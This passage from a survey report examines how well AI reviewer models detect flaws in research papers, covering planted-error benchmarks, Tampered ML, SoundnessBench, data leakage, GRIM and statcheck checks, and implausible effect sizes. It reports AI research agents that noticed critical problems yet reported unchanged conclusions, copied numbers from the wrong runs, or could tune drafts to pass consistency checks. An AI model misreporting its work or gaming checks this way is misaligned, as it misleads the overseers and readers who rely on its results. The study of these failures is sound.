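Zubeldia and colleagues also counted wrong flags on the 30 clean papers. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's flags were judged wrong, excluding the two small open models. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three, which were models with structured instructions.

Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, the judges found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Half of all false flags were about mathematics. Shorter instructions also led to more false flags in astrophysics, where 17% to 27% of the single models' flags were false with the 471-word version, compared with 3% to 6% with the long version.

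These rates are per flag, while the false-alarm rates given so far are per paper. GPT-5.5 with structured instructions raised 69 flags on the 15 clean machine-learning papers, and nine of those flags (13%) were false. If the nine fell at random, about seven of the 15 papers would have at least one, giving a per-paper rate of roughly 46%. The clean papers are also ordinary preprints, so they may contain genuine errors of their own.

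The detection rates can be trusted more than the false-flag rates. One of the researchers judged all the reviews of one astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high. Nobody checked the false flags this way, and the judge models agreed with one another far less on them. The false-flag count also includes only flags that the panel considered clearly false.

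Authors who use such tools report more problems. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had tried an earlier version of Google's tool before submitting to two conferences. Only 65% of the 733 respondents at ICML, a machine-learning conference, said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, as did 56% of the 124 at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. At both conferences, over 90% still called the feedback very or mostly helpful, which fits the lower standard for a tool that only gives advice.

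### Agentic reviewers and pooled reviews

In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared four complete review systems on papers with planted errors from eight fields, ranging from econometrics to genomics. OpenAIReview, an open-source system from a University of Chicago lab, performed best. It reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims to detect later passages that contradict earlier ones. With GPT-5.5 as its model, it found 71.6% of the planted errors. GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found 59.8%, and Reviewer3, a commercial system, found 26.5%.

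Reviewer3's advice may still be useful despite its low score, because it reports only a handful of high-priority problems. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, by comparison, averaged 19 comments per paper in a separate test on conference submissions. Nguyen and colleagues planted a median of 46 errors for each source paper, far more than Zubeldia and colleagues did, so a short list could not cover them all. However, Nguyen and colleagues ran every selectable model with reasoning switched off, which probably lowered the scores.

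Different models miss different errors. Pooling the comments from all six models that Nguyen and colleagues tried in OpenAIReview raised detection to 83.3%. Litvak (2026) found a larger gain in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, using 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

Pooling also combines the wrong flags, which neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues counted. Jayaram and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error each time. After ten runs, a person would have about 100 issues to read, and on average one would be the critical error. Pooling is therefore more attractive when a person or program can check each flag easily.

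### The planted errors closest to statistical flaws

Most of these errors tell us little about p-hacking or data leakage. Two studies planted something closer.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026), Alharbi audited two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, by inserting 145 errors into 55 conference submissions. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to cross-check claims, numbers and figures. Neither model found any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend. For papers that the conference had clearly rejected, both models gave average scores of at least 7 out of 10, compared with 3.4 from human reviewers.

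P-value errors were the easiest type to find. From the text alone, Pixtral-Large found 67% of them and Qwen found 28%. With the figures included, Pixtral-Large found 71% and Qwen found 17%. Pixtral-Large's results need some caution because the model also proposed the errors and judged which ones the reviewers found, although its judgments matched human ones in 92% of the 63 cases checked.

In Alharbi's example of a p-value error, a paper originally said its method "significantly outperforms the baseline". The altered version adds "(p = 0.08)", which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. A reviewer only needs to know the convention to see the contradiction. A p-hacked result, by contrast, would normally have a p-value comfortably below 0.05, and nothing in the sentence would look wrong.

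The audit also includes an error about training and test data. The original paper said that the researchers used non-overlapping splits, and the altered version says that they trained and evaluated on the same split. Alharbi groups this with other reversed statements as "logical" errors and doesn't give it a separate detection rate. It is also an unusual form of data leakage because the setup section still describes separate splits, so a reviewer can catch the error by comparing two sentences, without understanding why leakage matters.

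Nguyen and colleagues planted flaws in experimental design and analysis, and OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85.2% of them. This was its best category, compared with 47.3% for small edits to equations. The category combines reversed causation, misinterpreted results and p-hacking, and they don't report a separate rate for p-hacking. Their example of p-hacking is a paper altered to say that the researchers ran the experiment with several random seeds and reported only the best run.

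This is encouraging evidence that a strong model can recognise bad practice when a paper describes it. But the planted sentence disclosed the bad practice. Without that sentence, the paper would have looked better even though the practice was just as bad.

### What planted errors leave out

These tests leave out undisclosed choices because a fair test needs errors that a reviewer could in principle find. Xi and colleagues asked for errors detectable from the text alone, and Alharbi kept the contradicting evidence in each paper. Son and colleagues, who used real errors, removed any that required outside data or code to detect. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude cases where an agent runs twenty analyses and reports only one. Researchers can't plant that flaw by editing a finished paper, because the text could be identical to that of an honest paper.

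Planted errors also tend to leave the rest of the paper unchanged. If someone edits a methods section to say that test data entered training, the results table still contains scores from an experiment that kept test and training data separate. Real leakage would inflate the scores, and the abstract, tables and conclusions would all be consistent with them. Consistency checks, which catch many planted errors, would find nothing wrong.

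Missing controls are also difficult to plant. Zubeldia and colleagues left them out, along with the question of whether a paper's experiments are adequate, because such matters are harder to quantify and generally have no clear right answer to score against. Litvak's results suggest that models are weak at noticing omissions. Even pooling every system's reviews left seven errors undetected, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. To notice a deletion, a reviewer has to know what should have been there. These seven misses do not show, however, that models overlook most omissions.

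Finally, models planted most of these errors, which limits those errors to mistakes a model can generate. Nguyen and colleagues used one model to write the errors and another to filter them, and they warn that both may share tendencies with the models being tested. The errors may then be the kind that models detect most easily, which would make detection rates too high. Checking the errors by hand confirms that they are real mistakes, but not that they resemble the mistakes researchers and agents make.

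For these reasons, 70% to 80% is better read as a detection rate for visible, local errors than for statistical flaws. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which human experts also missed major errors.

### What a detection rate means for papers that pass

Suppose a reviewer model detects 80% of flawed papers and wrongly flags only 10% of sound ones. The 10% is optimistic, given the estimate of 46% for GPT-5.5's false flags. Even with these rates, the probability that an approved paper is sound depends on the share of papers that were flawed to begin with.

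The table shows outcomes for 1,000 papers at two base rates. The higher rate, 84%, is the share of submissions that failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, and is used here to represent a badly behaved group of research agents.

| | 10% of papers flawed | 84% of papers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 80 | 672 |
| Sound papers flagged | 90 | 16 |
| Flawed papers passed | 20 | 168 |
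| Sound papers passed | 810 | 144 |
| Share of flagged papers that are flawed | 47% | 98% |
| Share of passed papers that are flawed | 2% | 54% |

The same reviewer would be a useful filter when few papers are flawed and a nearly useless one when most are. When few are flawed, only about 2% of the approved papers have a flaw, although slightly more than half of the flags are on sound papers. When most are flawed, almost every flag is right, but more than half of the approved papers are flawed too.

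In general, if *b* is the share of papers that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of approved papers that are flawed is

b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

To cut this share to 5% when 84% of papers are flawed, the reviewer would need a detection rate of about 99%, with false alarms still at 10%. None of the systems above came close to that rate, even on visible errors. Improving the generator models may be easier. At a detection rate of 80%, the share would fall below 5% if fewer than about 19% of papers were flawed.

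If a flaw leaves no trace in the paper, the reviewer flags flawed and sound papers equally often, so *d* equals *f*. The share of approved papers with that flaw is then *b*, and an editor can't use the review to judge whether a paper has it.

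## Recognising leakage and other unsound experiment designs

A reviewer can catch a contradiction by comparing two passages, but when authors accurately describe an unsound design, the reviewer has to work out its consequences.

### A worked case of leakage

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, part of the user guide to a popular machine-learning library, contains a simple example. A dataset has 200 rows with 10,000 features each, and the task is to predict which of two classes a row belongs to. Every feature and every label is random, so no method can reliably beat 50% on new rows. A researcher picks the 25 features most strongly associated with the labels, splits the rows into training and test sets, trains a classifier and scores it on the test set. The score is 76%. If the researcher splits the data first and picks the features using only the training rows, the score is 50%.

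The researcher could describe the faulty version truthfully: "We selected the 25 most predictive features and then held out a quarter of the data for testing." The description sounds careful because it mentions held-out data.

The score is too high because random features correlate slightly with the labels by chance. With 200 rows, a typical correlation is about 1/√200 ≈ 0.07 in size, but the strongest 25 of 10,000 will all exceed roughly 0.21. The researcher chose those 25 features using every row, so their chance correlations exist in the test rows as well as the training rows. The classifier learns these correlations from the training rows and benefits from them in the test, but they would disappear on new data.

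To catch this, a reviewer has to notice that selection came before the split and realise that picking "predictive" features means using the labels, including those of the test rows. The reviewer must then judge how much the error matters, which varies. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) screened 95 papers that used recordings of brain activity to detect schizophrenia. In 34 of them, the researchers had selected features before splitting the data, and in another 10 the description was too vague to tell.

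Racz and Csukly then ran analyses with and without the fault on three public datasets. When they kept only ten features out of several hundred, the fault raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on average. When they kept half of the features and used a different classifier, it had a negligible effect. A reviewer would be right to flag the fault in both cases, even though it made the result badly wrong only in the first.

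The more damaging fault was splitting one person's recordings between the training and test sets, which lets a model recognise the person instead of the illness. It affected 41 of the 95 papers, and it raised accuracy by up to 33 points in Racz and Csukly's own tests.

### How Tampered ML creates unsound designs

*Tampered ML*, which Soroush Ebadian and colleagues released in October 2026, tests this kind of reasoning across many types of experiment design. Each of its 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals contains one that is faithful to a published machine-learning experiment and a copy with a small edit that makes it unsound. The reviewer model must pick the sounder proposal. The researchers built the benchmark with automated alignment research in mind, since much of that work consists of deciding which experiments to run.

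The study started with 981 papers that three leading conferences had chosen for talks or spotlights. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the facts about a central experiment and marked anything not stated in the paper as unspecified. It then rewrote the facts as a proposal of about 1,000 words. Separate checks compared the facts with the paper and the proposal with the facts.

Next, the model planned a flaw and edited the proposal to introduce it. Planning the flaw first helped to keep the edit methodological instead of stylistic. The median edit changed only 2% of the text, or about 20 words. Each pair then had to pass four gates:

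- The edited detail had to differ from what the paper's authors did, and could not match another variant of the experiment in the same paper.
- The edit had to change the experiment that someone would run, so that no single implementation could satisfy both proposals.
- A reviewer had to be able to detect the flaw from the pair alone, without the paper.
- The wording could not give away which proposal was the edited one.

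If a pair failed, the model had one chance to repair it. The researchers then removed the pairs that a panel of models had solved in both presentation orders, leaving 1,858.

Few of the planted flaws are strictly statistical. The largest category, at 20.5%, is confounded comparisons, where the edit changes a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody can tell which caused the result. Other edits give one method more tuning than the one it is compared with, use a metric that does not match the claim, or make the evaluation circular. Data leakage accounts for 2.8%, or about 52 pairs.

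Stronger models beat weaker ones in every category, although the pattern is less clear among the best models. The researchers report the category results only in a chart, without exact numbers. Even an exact score for leakage would be uncertain, because with 52 pairs a score of 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

### How presentation order changes the verdict

Each model sees every pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it picks the original both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%. A model that always picked the first proposal would score 0%, but it would score 50% if each order were scored separately.

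Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 144 pairs in at least one order, and its score falls to 73.5% if those count as errors. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, or 66% when each order counts separately. Swapping the two proposals changed whether Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 871 of the 1,858 pairs, nearly half, compared with 261 pairs for GPT-5.5.

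When a model was right in only one order, it was often the order with the original first. The researchers have no clear explanation for this. To check whether these successes were lucky guesses, they gave another model the reviewer's reasoning and the hidden description of the flaw. In 92% of its one-order successes, Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it was a flaw. It could therefore find the flaw in one order and still choose the flawed design when the order was reversed.

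This suggests that the models often have the necessary knowledge but do not give the flaw enough weight.

### Mistaking detail, disclosure and convention for rigour

The models' written reasons show some of the ways this happens. In one tampered proposal, the image captions leaked information about the right answers. A model noticed the leak but called it minor, and wrote that it was "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure". Disclosing a leak makes it easier to find but doesn't stop it from inflating the score.

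Another model chose a tampered design because it followed common practice in its field. In a third case, the edit excluded certain failures from the calculation of a win rate. The model called this exclusion a red flag when the original design was presented first, but a perfect solution when the original was presented second. Models also repeated the tampered proposal's justification as if it were evidence, or relied on details of the published paper that they recalled incorrectly. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate recurring patterns, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is.

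On 896 of the harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when they also named the type of flaw. The models also did better when given separate critiques of both designs, sorted by severity, even without being told that anyone had tampered with one of the designs.

In practice, nobody can tell a reviewer model which flaw a paper contains, but one could ask it about leakage in every paper, then about confounding, and so on. However, a model told to look for leakage might wrongly report it in sound papers. *Tampered ML* cannot measure that risk, because one of the two designs is always flawed.

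### What the 77.9% means

Some of the planted flaws in this benchmark are debatable, so even a perfect reviewer would not score 100%. The researchers recruited 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to review 210 pairs, with one person reviewing each pair. Reviewers first chose one of the two designs without knowing which was the original, then read about the planted flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. They judged 166 of the pairs valid. The sample included extra pairs that strong models had failed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

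Most of the rejected pairs involved an edit that changed the method without clearly making it worse, so some of Opus 5's apparent errors are reasonable disagreements. But even if it failed every invalid pair, a score of 77.9% means it also failed about 9% of the valid ones. Removing the easy pairs also lowered the scores, so Opus 5 would probably do better on an unfiltered set of flaws like these.

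The paired format, by contrast, makes the task easier than reviewing a real paper, and this effect is probably the stronger of the two. A reviewer with two nearly identical proposals can find the 20 words that differ and consider only those. A real paper comes with no sound version for comparison, and it may have several flaws or none.

To test how much the comparison helps, the researchers had models score each proposal alone three times, from 0 to 100. A model succeeded on a pair if the original's average score was higher than the tampered version's. Opus 5 was again the best model, but it succeeded on only 68.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse than when it saw both proposals together. Even this test is lenient, because the flawed proposal only has to score lower than the original, not below the fixed threshold a filter would use.

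### Accepting or rejecting a single proposal

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested decisions of that kind in *SoundnessBench*. They extracted 1,099 proposals, without the results, from submissions to the ICLR conference. They labelled 641 proposals sound because the conference's human reviewers had given the papers an average soundness score of at least 3, and 458 unsound because the average was 2 or lower. They excluded papers with averages in between and papers on which the reviewers disagreed.

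Twelve models judged each proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, and the strict one told the model to answer "low soundness" unless the design was clearly strong. The table gives the average result and the results for two of the better models.

| Reviewer and prompt | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 26.0% | 8.2% |
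| Average of 12 models, strict | 80.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 33.6% |

With the standard prompt, the average model approved 74% of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt mostly made the models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal it reviewed.

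The average model does little to filter out unsound proposals. About 42% of the proposals were unsound, and among those that a reviewer with the average rates would approve under the standard prompt, 37% would still be unsound. The strict prompt would lower this to 28%, but the reviewer would also reject nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals. The standard prompt is more useful for advice than for filtering, at least with some models. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected unsound proposals at ten times the rate of sound ones, so its rare rejections deserve attention, although its approvals are weak evidence that a proposal is sound.

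The conference reviewers had seen the results, so they might have marked down sound plans that turned out badly. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, but the models' leniency evidently doesn't come from the original labels alone.

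The models do respond to the content of a design. When Ho and colleagues edited 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis at all, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model was much less sensitive to subtler flaws. A reviewing agent that retrieved earlier papers still approved about two-thirds of the unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

These twelve models all predate Claude Opus 5, which did far better than Opus 4.6 on *Tampered ML*, so current models may be less lenient.

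### Finding leakage in papers and code

Neither benchmark gives a usable detection rate for leakage itself. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) tested six models directly on a published study of gesture recognition for rescue drones. The drone researchers had filmed six people, put 90% of the samples in the training set and 10% in the test set, and reported about 99% accuracy. Varga infers that they split individual video frames at random, so the same people appeared in both sets. This fault did the most damage in the schizophrenia studies.

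All six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified leakage, citing the nearly perfect results and the training and test scores that rose almost in step. This shows that models can infer leakage that the authors did not recognise. However, Varga tested only one paper and asked specifically whether its results were free of leakage. Because there was no sound paper for comparison, we cannot tell whether the same prompt would have led all six models to report leakage where there was none.

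A test in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) has the opposite gap, because it included no functions with known leaks. Four models each checked 30 share-price prediction functions for any use of future data, and all 120 verdicts were "clean". A model that always answered "clean" would have produced the same verdicts, though the researchers also read the functions themselves.

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) provides better measurements, but for code. A large model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes narrow yes-or-no questions in advance, and a small model that runs on a single graphics card answers them for each file. One question is whether the code computes averages or similar statistics from all the data before splitting it, which is close to the worked case above. Samsonau ran the tool on notebooks from the data-science site Kaggle that people had already labelled for leakage.

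| Type of leakage | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing: test data influences a step such as scaling or feature selection | 100% | 65% |
| Multi-test: repeated use of the test data to choose a model | 18% | 80% |
| Overlap: test data, or material derived from it, ends up in the training data | 0% | – |

The differences are probably due in part to how much code a reviewer has to follow. Two lines in the wrong order can cause preprocessing leakage, whereas to recognise multi-test leakage, a reviewer must track how the test scores influenced later choices. This type is also the closest to post-hoc selection, and the tool missed more than four-fifths of it.

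Precision was much worse on code from published scientific papers. Of the 21 findings the tool classed as critical, a category that includes leakage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 upheld only five (24%). The tool used a small model and read one file at a time, so a frontier model reading a whole repository might do considerably better. Samsonau also notes that conventional programs that trace data flow without a language model are currently more precise for the types of leakage they cover.

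Simply asking a model about leakage used to work badly. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (2025) tested a GPT model on short pieces of code, 6% of which contained a leak. Given three examples of each class, the model found 52% of the leaks, but only 19% of the pieces it flagged contained one, so it wrongly flagged about 14% of the leak-free pieces. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task found 70% of the leaks, and 86% of the pieces it flagged contained one.

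Low precision matters less when people use a model to search for suspect papers. Jerdee (2025), in *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, used language models to narrow 5 million papers to 1,000, and doubled the number of papers known to be affected by leakage. A search like this can be valuable even if it misses most of the affected papers.

One form of leakage may be undetectable from the paper or its code. If researchers test a commercial language model on public data, the model may have been trained on the answers, and the company may not disclose its training data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in 57% of the papers it examined on language models in security research. It also tried to check for this form by asking commercial models to reproduce material from a public collection of software vulnerabilities, and none did. That is weak evidence that the models were not trained on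 the material, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

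## Checking for implausible effects and impossible numbers

A paper's results can reveal a flaw that its methods section does not. A reported number may be arithmetically impossible, contradict another number, or describe an effect too large to be credible. Rule-based programs have long been able to check for the first two problems, but judging whether an effect is too large takes knowledge of the field.

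### Impossible means

Suppose a paper reports that 28 people answered a question on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that their mean answer was 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19. This check is called GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced it in *The GRIM Test* and tried it on 260 psychology articles. They could test means in 71 of them, and 36 of those appeared to have at least one impossible mean. An extension called GRIMMER applies similar reasoning to standard deviations.

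A program can do the division, but someone has to establish what went into the mean. If each person's score was the average of three questions, there were 84 answers, and a mean of 5.19 is possible because 436 divided by 84 rounds to 5.19. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute about this in studies of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic said some of the reported means were impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible.

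GRIM also loses power as samples grow. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so the test would catch about 72% of randomly mistyped means. With 90 answers it would catch about 10%, and with 100 or more it would catch none.

The same arithmetic applies to machine-learning scores. On a test of 150 questions, a single run can score 71.3% or 72.0%, but not 71.6%. The average of three runs can be 71.6%, so a reviewer must first find out how many runs the paper averaged.

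### Recomputing p-values

The p-value from a t-test can be calculated from the t statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. If a paper reports t(28) = 2.20, the two-sided p-value should be about .036. If the paper gives p = .01, at least one of the numbers is wrong or the authors did something they have not explained.

A program called statcheck automates this comparison. Of the 16,695 psychology articles it checked, half had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 13% had an inconsistency that changed whether a result was statistically significant (summarised in Pleunes, 2025, *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*).

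In a validation study, statcheck correctly classified at least 96% of the results it detected, but it detected only 61% of all results because it recognises only one reporting format. It can also flag a legitimate result as inconsistent. For example, some researchers apply the Bonferroni correction by multiplying their p-values instead of dividing the significance threshold, so the reported p-values no longer match their test statistics.

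### What a language model adds

A language model can find the numbers in ordinary prose and pass them to a fixed program for the calculation. Pleunes tested this arrangement with GPT-4o-mini on 40 articles. It found 93% of the 869 results that people had coded by hand. Among those it found, it caught 53 of 54 inconsistencies and wrongly flagged 11 other results, a precision of 83%. Three passes over an article cost about two cents. However, Pleunes had excluded eight articles whose results were in tables that the program could not read.

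The same approach failed for GRIM. Pleunes's program, using the larger GPT-4o, flagged 117 means in 40 articles, but Brown and Heathers had marked only 20 of those means as impossible, a precision of 17%. The true precision may be somewhat higher because their annotations were incomplete. The program also missed 41 of the 61 means that they had marked.

The numbers for a p-value check are usually side by side, but a mean and its sample size may be paragraphs apart. The program read only 1,000 words at a time. Current models can read an entire paper at once, which should help them find the sample sizes. Over half of the program's misses were in tables, and the model also often mistook continuous measurements for whole-number answers. In the planted-error tests, an agent that wrote its own scripts found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers.

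When a model does the whole check itself, its accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt. *Diagnostic efficacy of Kimi and DeepSeek in detecting statistical results errors* (Zheng, Jiang and Wang, 2025) tested the two Chinese models on 21 biomedical papers with errors in their statistical results and 21 without. DeepSeek in its reasoning mode found about half of the flawed papers when asked directly. When it went through each table with a prompt that used specialist terms, it found all 21 but wrongly flagged six of the sound papers, a false-alarm rate of 29%. At that rate, if one paper in ten had such errors, only 28% of the papers it flagged would actually have them.

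People miss these errors too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer papers presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of those four, a miscalculated percentage, but also found three others that the evaluator had missed.

### Fabricated data can be consistent

An impossible number is good evidence of an error, but fabricated data may contain none. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers.

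| Measure | Retracted papers | Comparison papers |
|---|---|---|
| Means that failed GRIM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Mean and standard deviation pairs that failed GRIMMER | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Tests with a p-value error that did not change significance | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Tests with a p-value error that changed significance | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Papers with a suspicious distribution of p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Median effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

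GRIM and GRIMMER barely separated the groups, although Crone often had to estimate the sample sizes. The retracted papers contained *fewer* p-value errors, possibly because ordinary software produces statistics that are consistent with one another even when the dataset is invented.

Only effect size clearly separated the retracted papers from the comparison papers. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two group means in standard deviations, so a d of 0.95 is a difference of almost one standard deviation. Crone had enough data to compare 36 of the retracted papers with their own comparison papers, and found significantly larger effects in 19 of the 36 (53%). Crone did not run the same test on the comparison papers, so the test's false-alarm rate is unknown. The retracted papers came mostly from social and personality psychology, and the method may work differently in other fields.

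An earlier experiment, which Crone summarises, offers some support. Psychologists fabricated results for real study designs, and extreme effect sizes were again among the best indicators of fabrication, along with standard deviations that were too similar to one another. Tests based on the distribution of p-values did little better than chance.

Consistency checks may be even less useful on papers written by AI agents. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect fabricated tables, points out that GRIM and statcheck were not designed for papers that a language model can generate in full. An agent can also run both checks on its own draft and correct whatever they flag. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the most common unsupported numbers in agents' papers were real values from the wrong run or experiment. A mean copied from another run with the same sample size would pass GRIM, and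 a reviewer would have to trace it to the logs to find the mistake.

### How large is too large?

A reviewer needs to compare an effect with others, but using published effects as the benchmark sets it too high, because researchers are more likely to publish large and significant results. Even Crone's comparison papers had a median effect well above the 0.32 that a large review of psychology found.

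*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with X, the effect on a person for whom the treatment works as intended. If real effects range from zero to X, their average is about X/2. If the treatment also has no effect on half the people, the overall average is about X/4. For example, if tutoring can raise a pupil's mark by 8 points when it works well, a realistic average gain is about 2 points. A paper that reports an average gain of 10 points deserves a closer look. The rule is a rough guide for planning studies, and the proportion of unaffected people is an assumption.

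A small study can produce an implausibly large effect without fraud. Gelman and colleagues imagine a medical trial with 100 people in each group and a standard error of 4 percentage points. The estimated difference in survival must be about 8 points or more to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 1 point, any significant estimate in the right direction will be roughly eight times the true difference or more.

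Measurement error also limits the correlation to expect between two measures. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from random error. If two questionnaires have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the expected correlation between their scores is at most √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.65, even if the underlying traits are perfectly correlated. A reported correlation of 0.85 would be suspicious, unless the sample was small or the questionnaires shared a source of error.

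In machine learning, a reviewer can compare a reported gain with the variation between training runs. Suppose repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so a reported gain of one point could easily be noise. A gain of 12 points is too large to be noise, but if earlier methods improved on one another by only a point or two, the reviewer should consider data leakage.

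A fixed program can make all these comparisons once someone supplies the reference values. A language model could in principle supply those values itself, by finding comparable studies or recalling what is normal in a field.

### Can models tell when a result is too good to be true?

There is little direct evidence on whether models can judge the size of an effect in a finished paper. The closest studies test related skills.

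*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested whether models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, noticed false results in projects based on neuroscience papers. The false results were plausible but contradicted the papers' findings. When the models saw these results in isolation and had to judge whether they were valid, many were right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

During a simulated project, the models could respond to a suspicious result by repeating the study. They sometimes caught even fewer false results this way, though they rarely repeated studies with true results. Cui attributes the decline to the burden of a long project, but the models may also have tended to avoid using a step to repeat a study. The false results did not have to be unusually large, so this tested scientific knowledge more than the ability to judge effect sizes.

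Newer models have some ability to weigh reported effects. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol results from related biology experiments, many with effect sizes and p-values, and asked them to estimate the probability that a further experiment would support a hypothesis. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Opus 5 would rank the supported one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%.

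The probabilities themselves were generally too low and, measured by squared error, not significantly better than answering 50% every time. These models could therefore help an editor decide which results to check first, but a rule such as "reject anything below 20%" would be unsafe. Training a smaller open model on such forecasts improved both its ranking and its probabilities, so the weakness is at least partly fixable.

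A model can also simulate a study's participants to predict the effect, which can then be compared with the effect the paper reports. Li and Ji (2026) found in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that realistic simulated answers were only weakly associated with accurate effect predictions. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), adding real answers from a quarter of the human sample halved the typical error in the individual tasks. A large gap between the predicted and reported effects may therefore be due to the model's error.

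Agents can also overlook results that would look absurd to a person. *Agon* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system, reports that a trained policy never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts. The system recorded every attempt as a normal completion because it had no expected result to compare them with. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why a reviewer should state the expected result before reading the reported one.

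### Real breakthroughs also look implausible

A check for implausible effects may flag the most important discoveries. Suppose that 1,000 papers include 10 real breakthroughs, 100 flawed papers and 890 ordinary sound ones. The check flags all the breakthroughs, half of the flawed papers and 2% of the ordinary ones. Of the roughly 78 flagged papers, 50 (64%) are flawed. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would lose all 10 breakthroughs and still let 50 flawed papers through.

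The objection is a good reason not to treat a flag as proof of an error, but the check is still useful. Rerunning the 78 flagged studies takes much less work than rerunning 1,000, and a real effect should appear again. But the rerun has to change whatever might be wrong. Running the same code on a leaked test set will reproduce the inflated score, so the reviewer needs fresh test data. If the concern is p-hacking, the reviewer needs a new sample and an analysis fixed in advance.

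Reanalysing the original data is a less demanding first step, and models can do some of this work. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) had models reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. Reanalysis can expose a calculation error, but if the data are fabricated, it may reproduce the false result.

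Someone also has to act on the flag. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 research projects by AI agents. In 82.5% of them, according to a model judge, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. Fei and colleagues consider the judge's verdicts less certain for this kind of failure than for mismatches between code and text. They suggest that the system could withhold a report until the agent changes the result or the claim.

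## Why p-hacking and forking paths rarely show in the finished paper

A search through many analyses can produce a moderate effect with a plausible p-value from a standard method, and none of the checks described so far would find anything wrong with it.

### One planned analysis and the best of a hundred

Suppose two agents use the same survey to study whether a training scheme raises wages. The first writes down one regression in advance, runs it and gets p = 0.01. The second runs a hundred regressions and reports only the one with the lowest p-value, which happens to be the same regression the first agent ran. If neither paper explains how the agent chose its regression, the two papers can match word for word.

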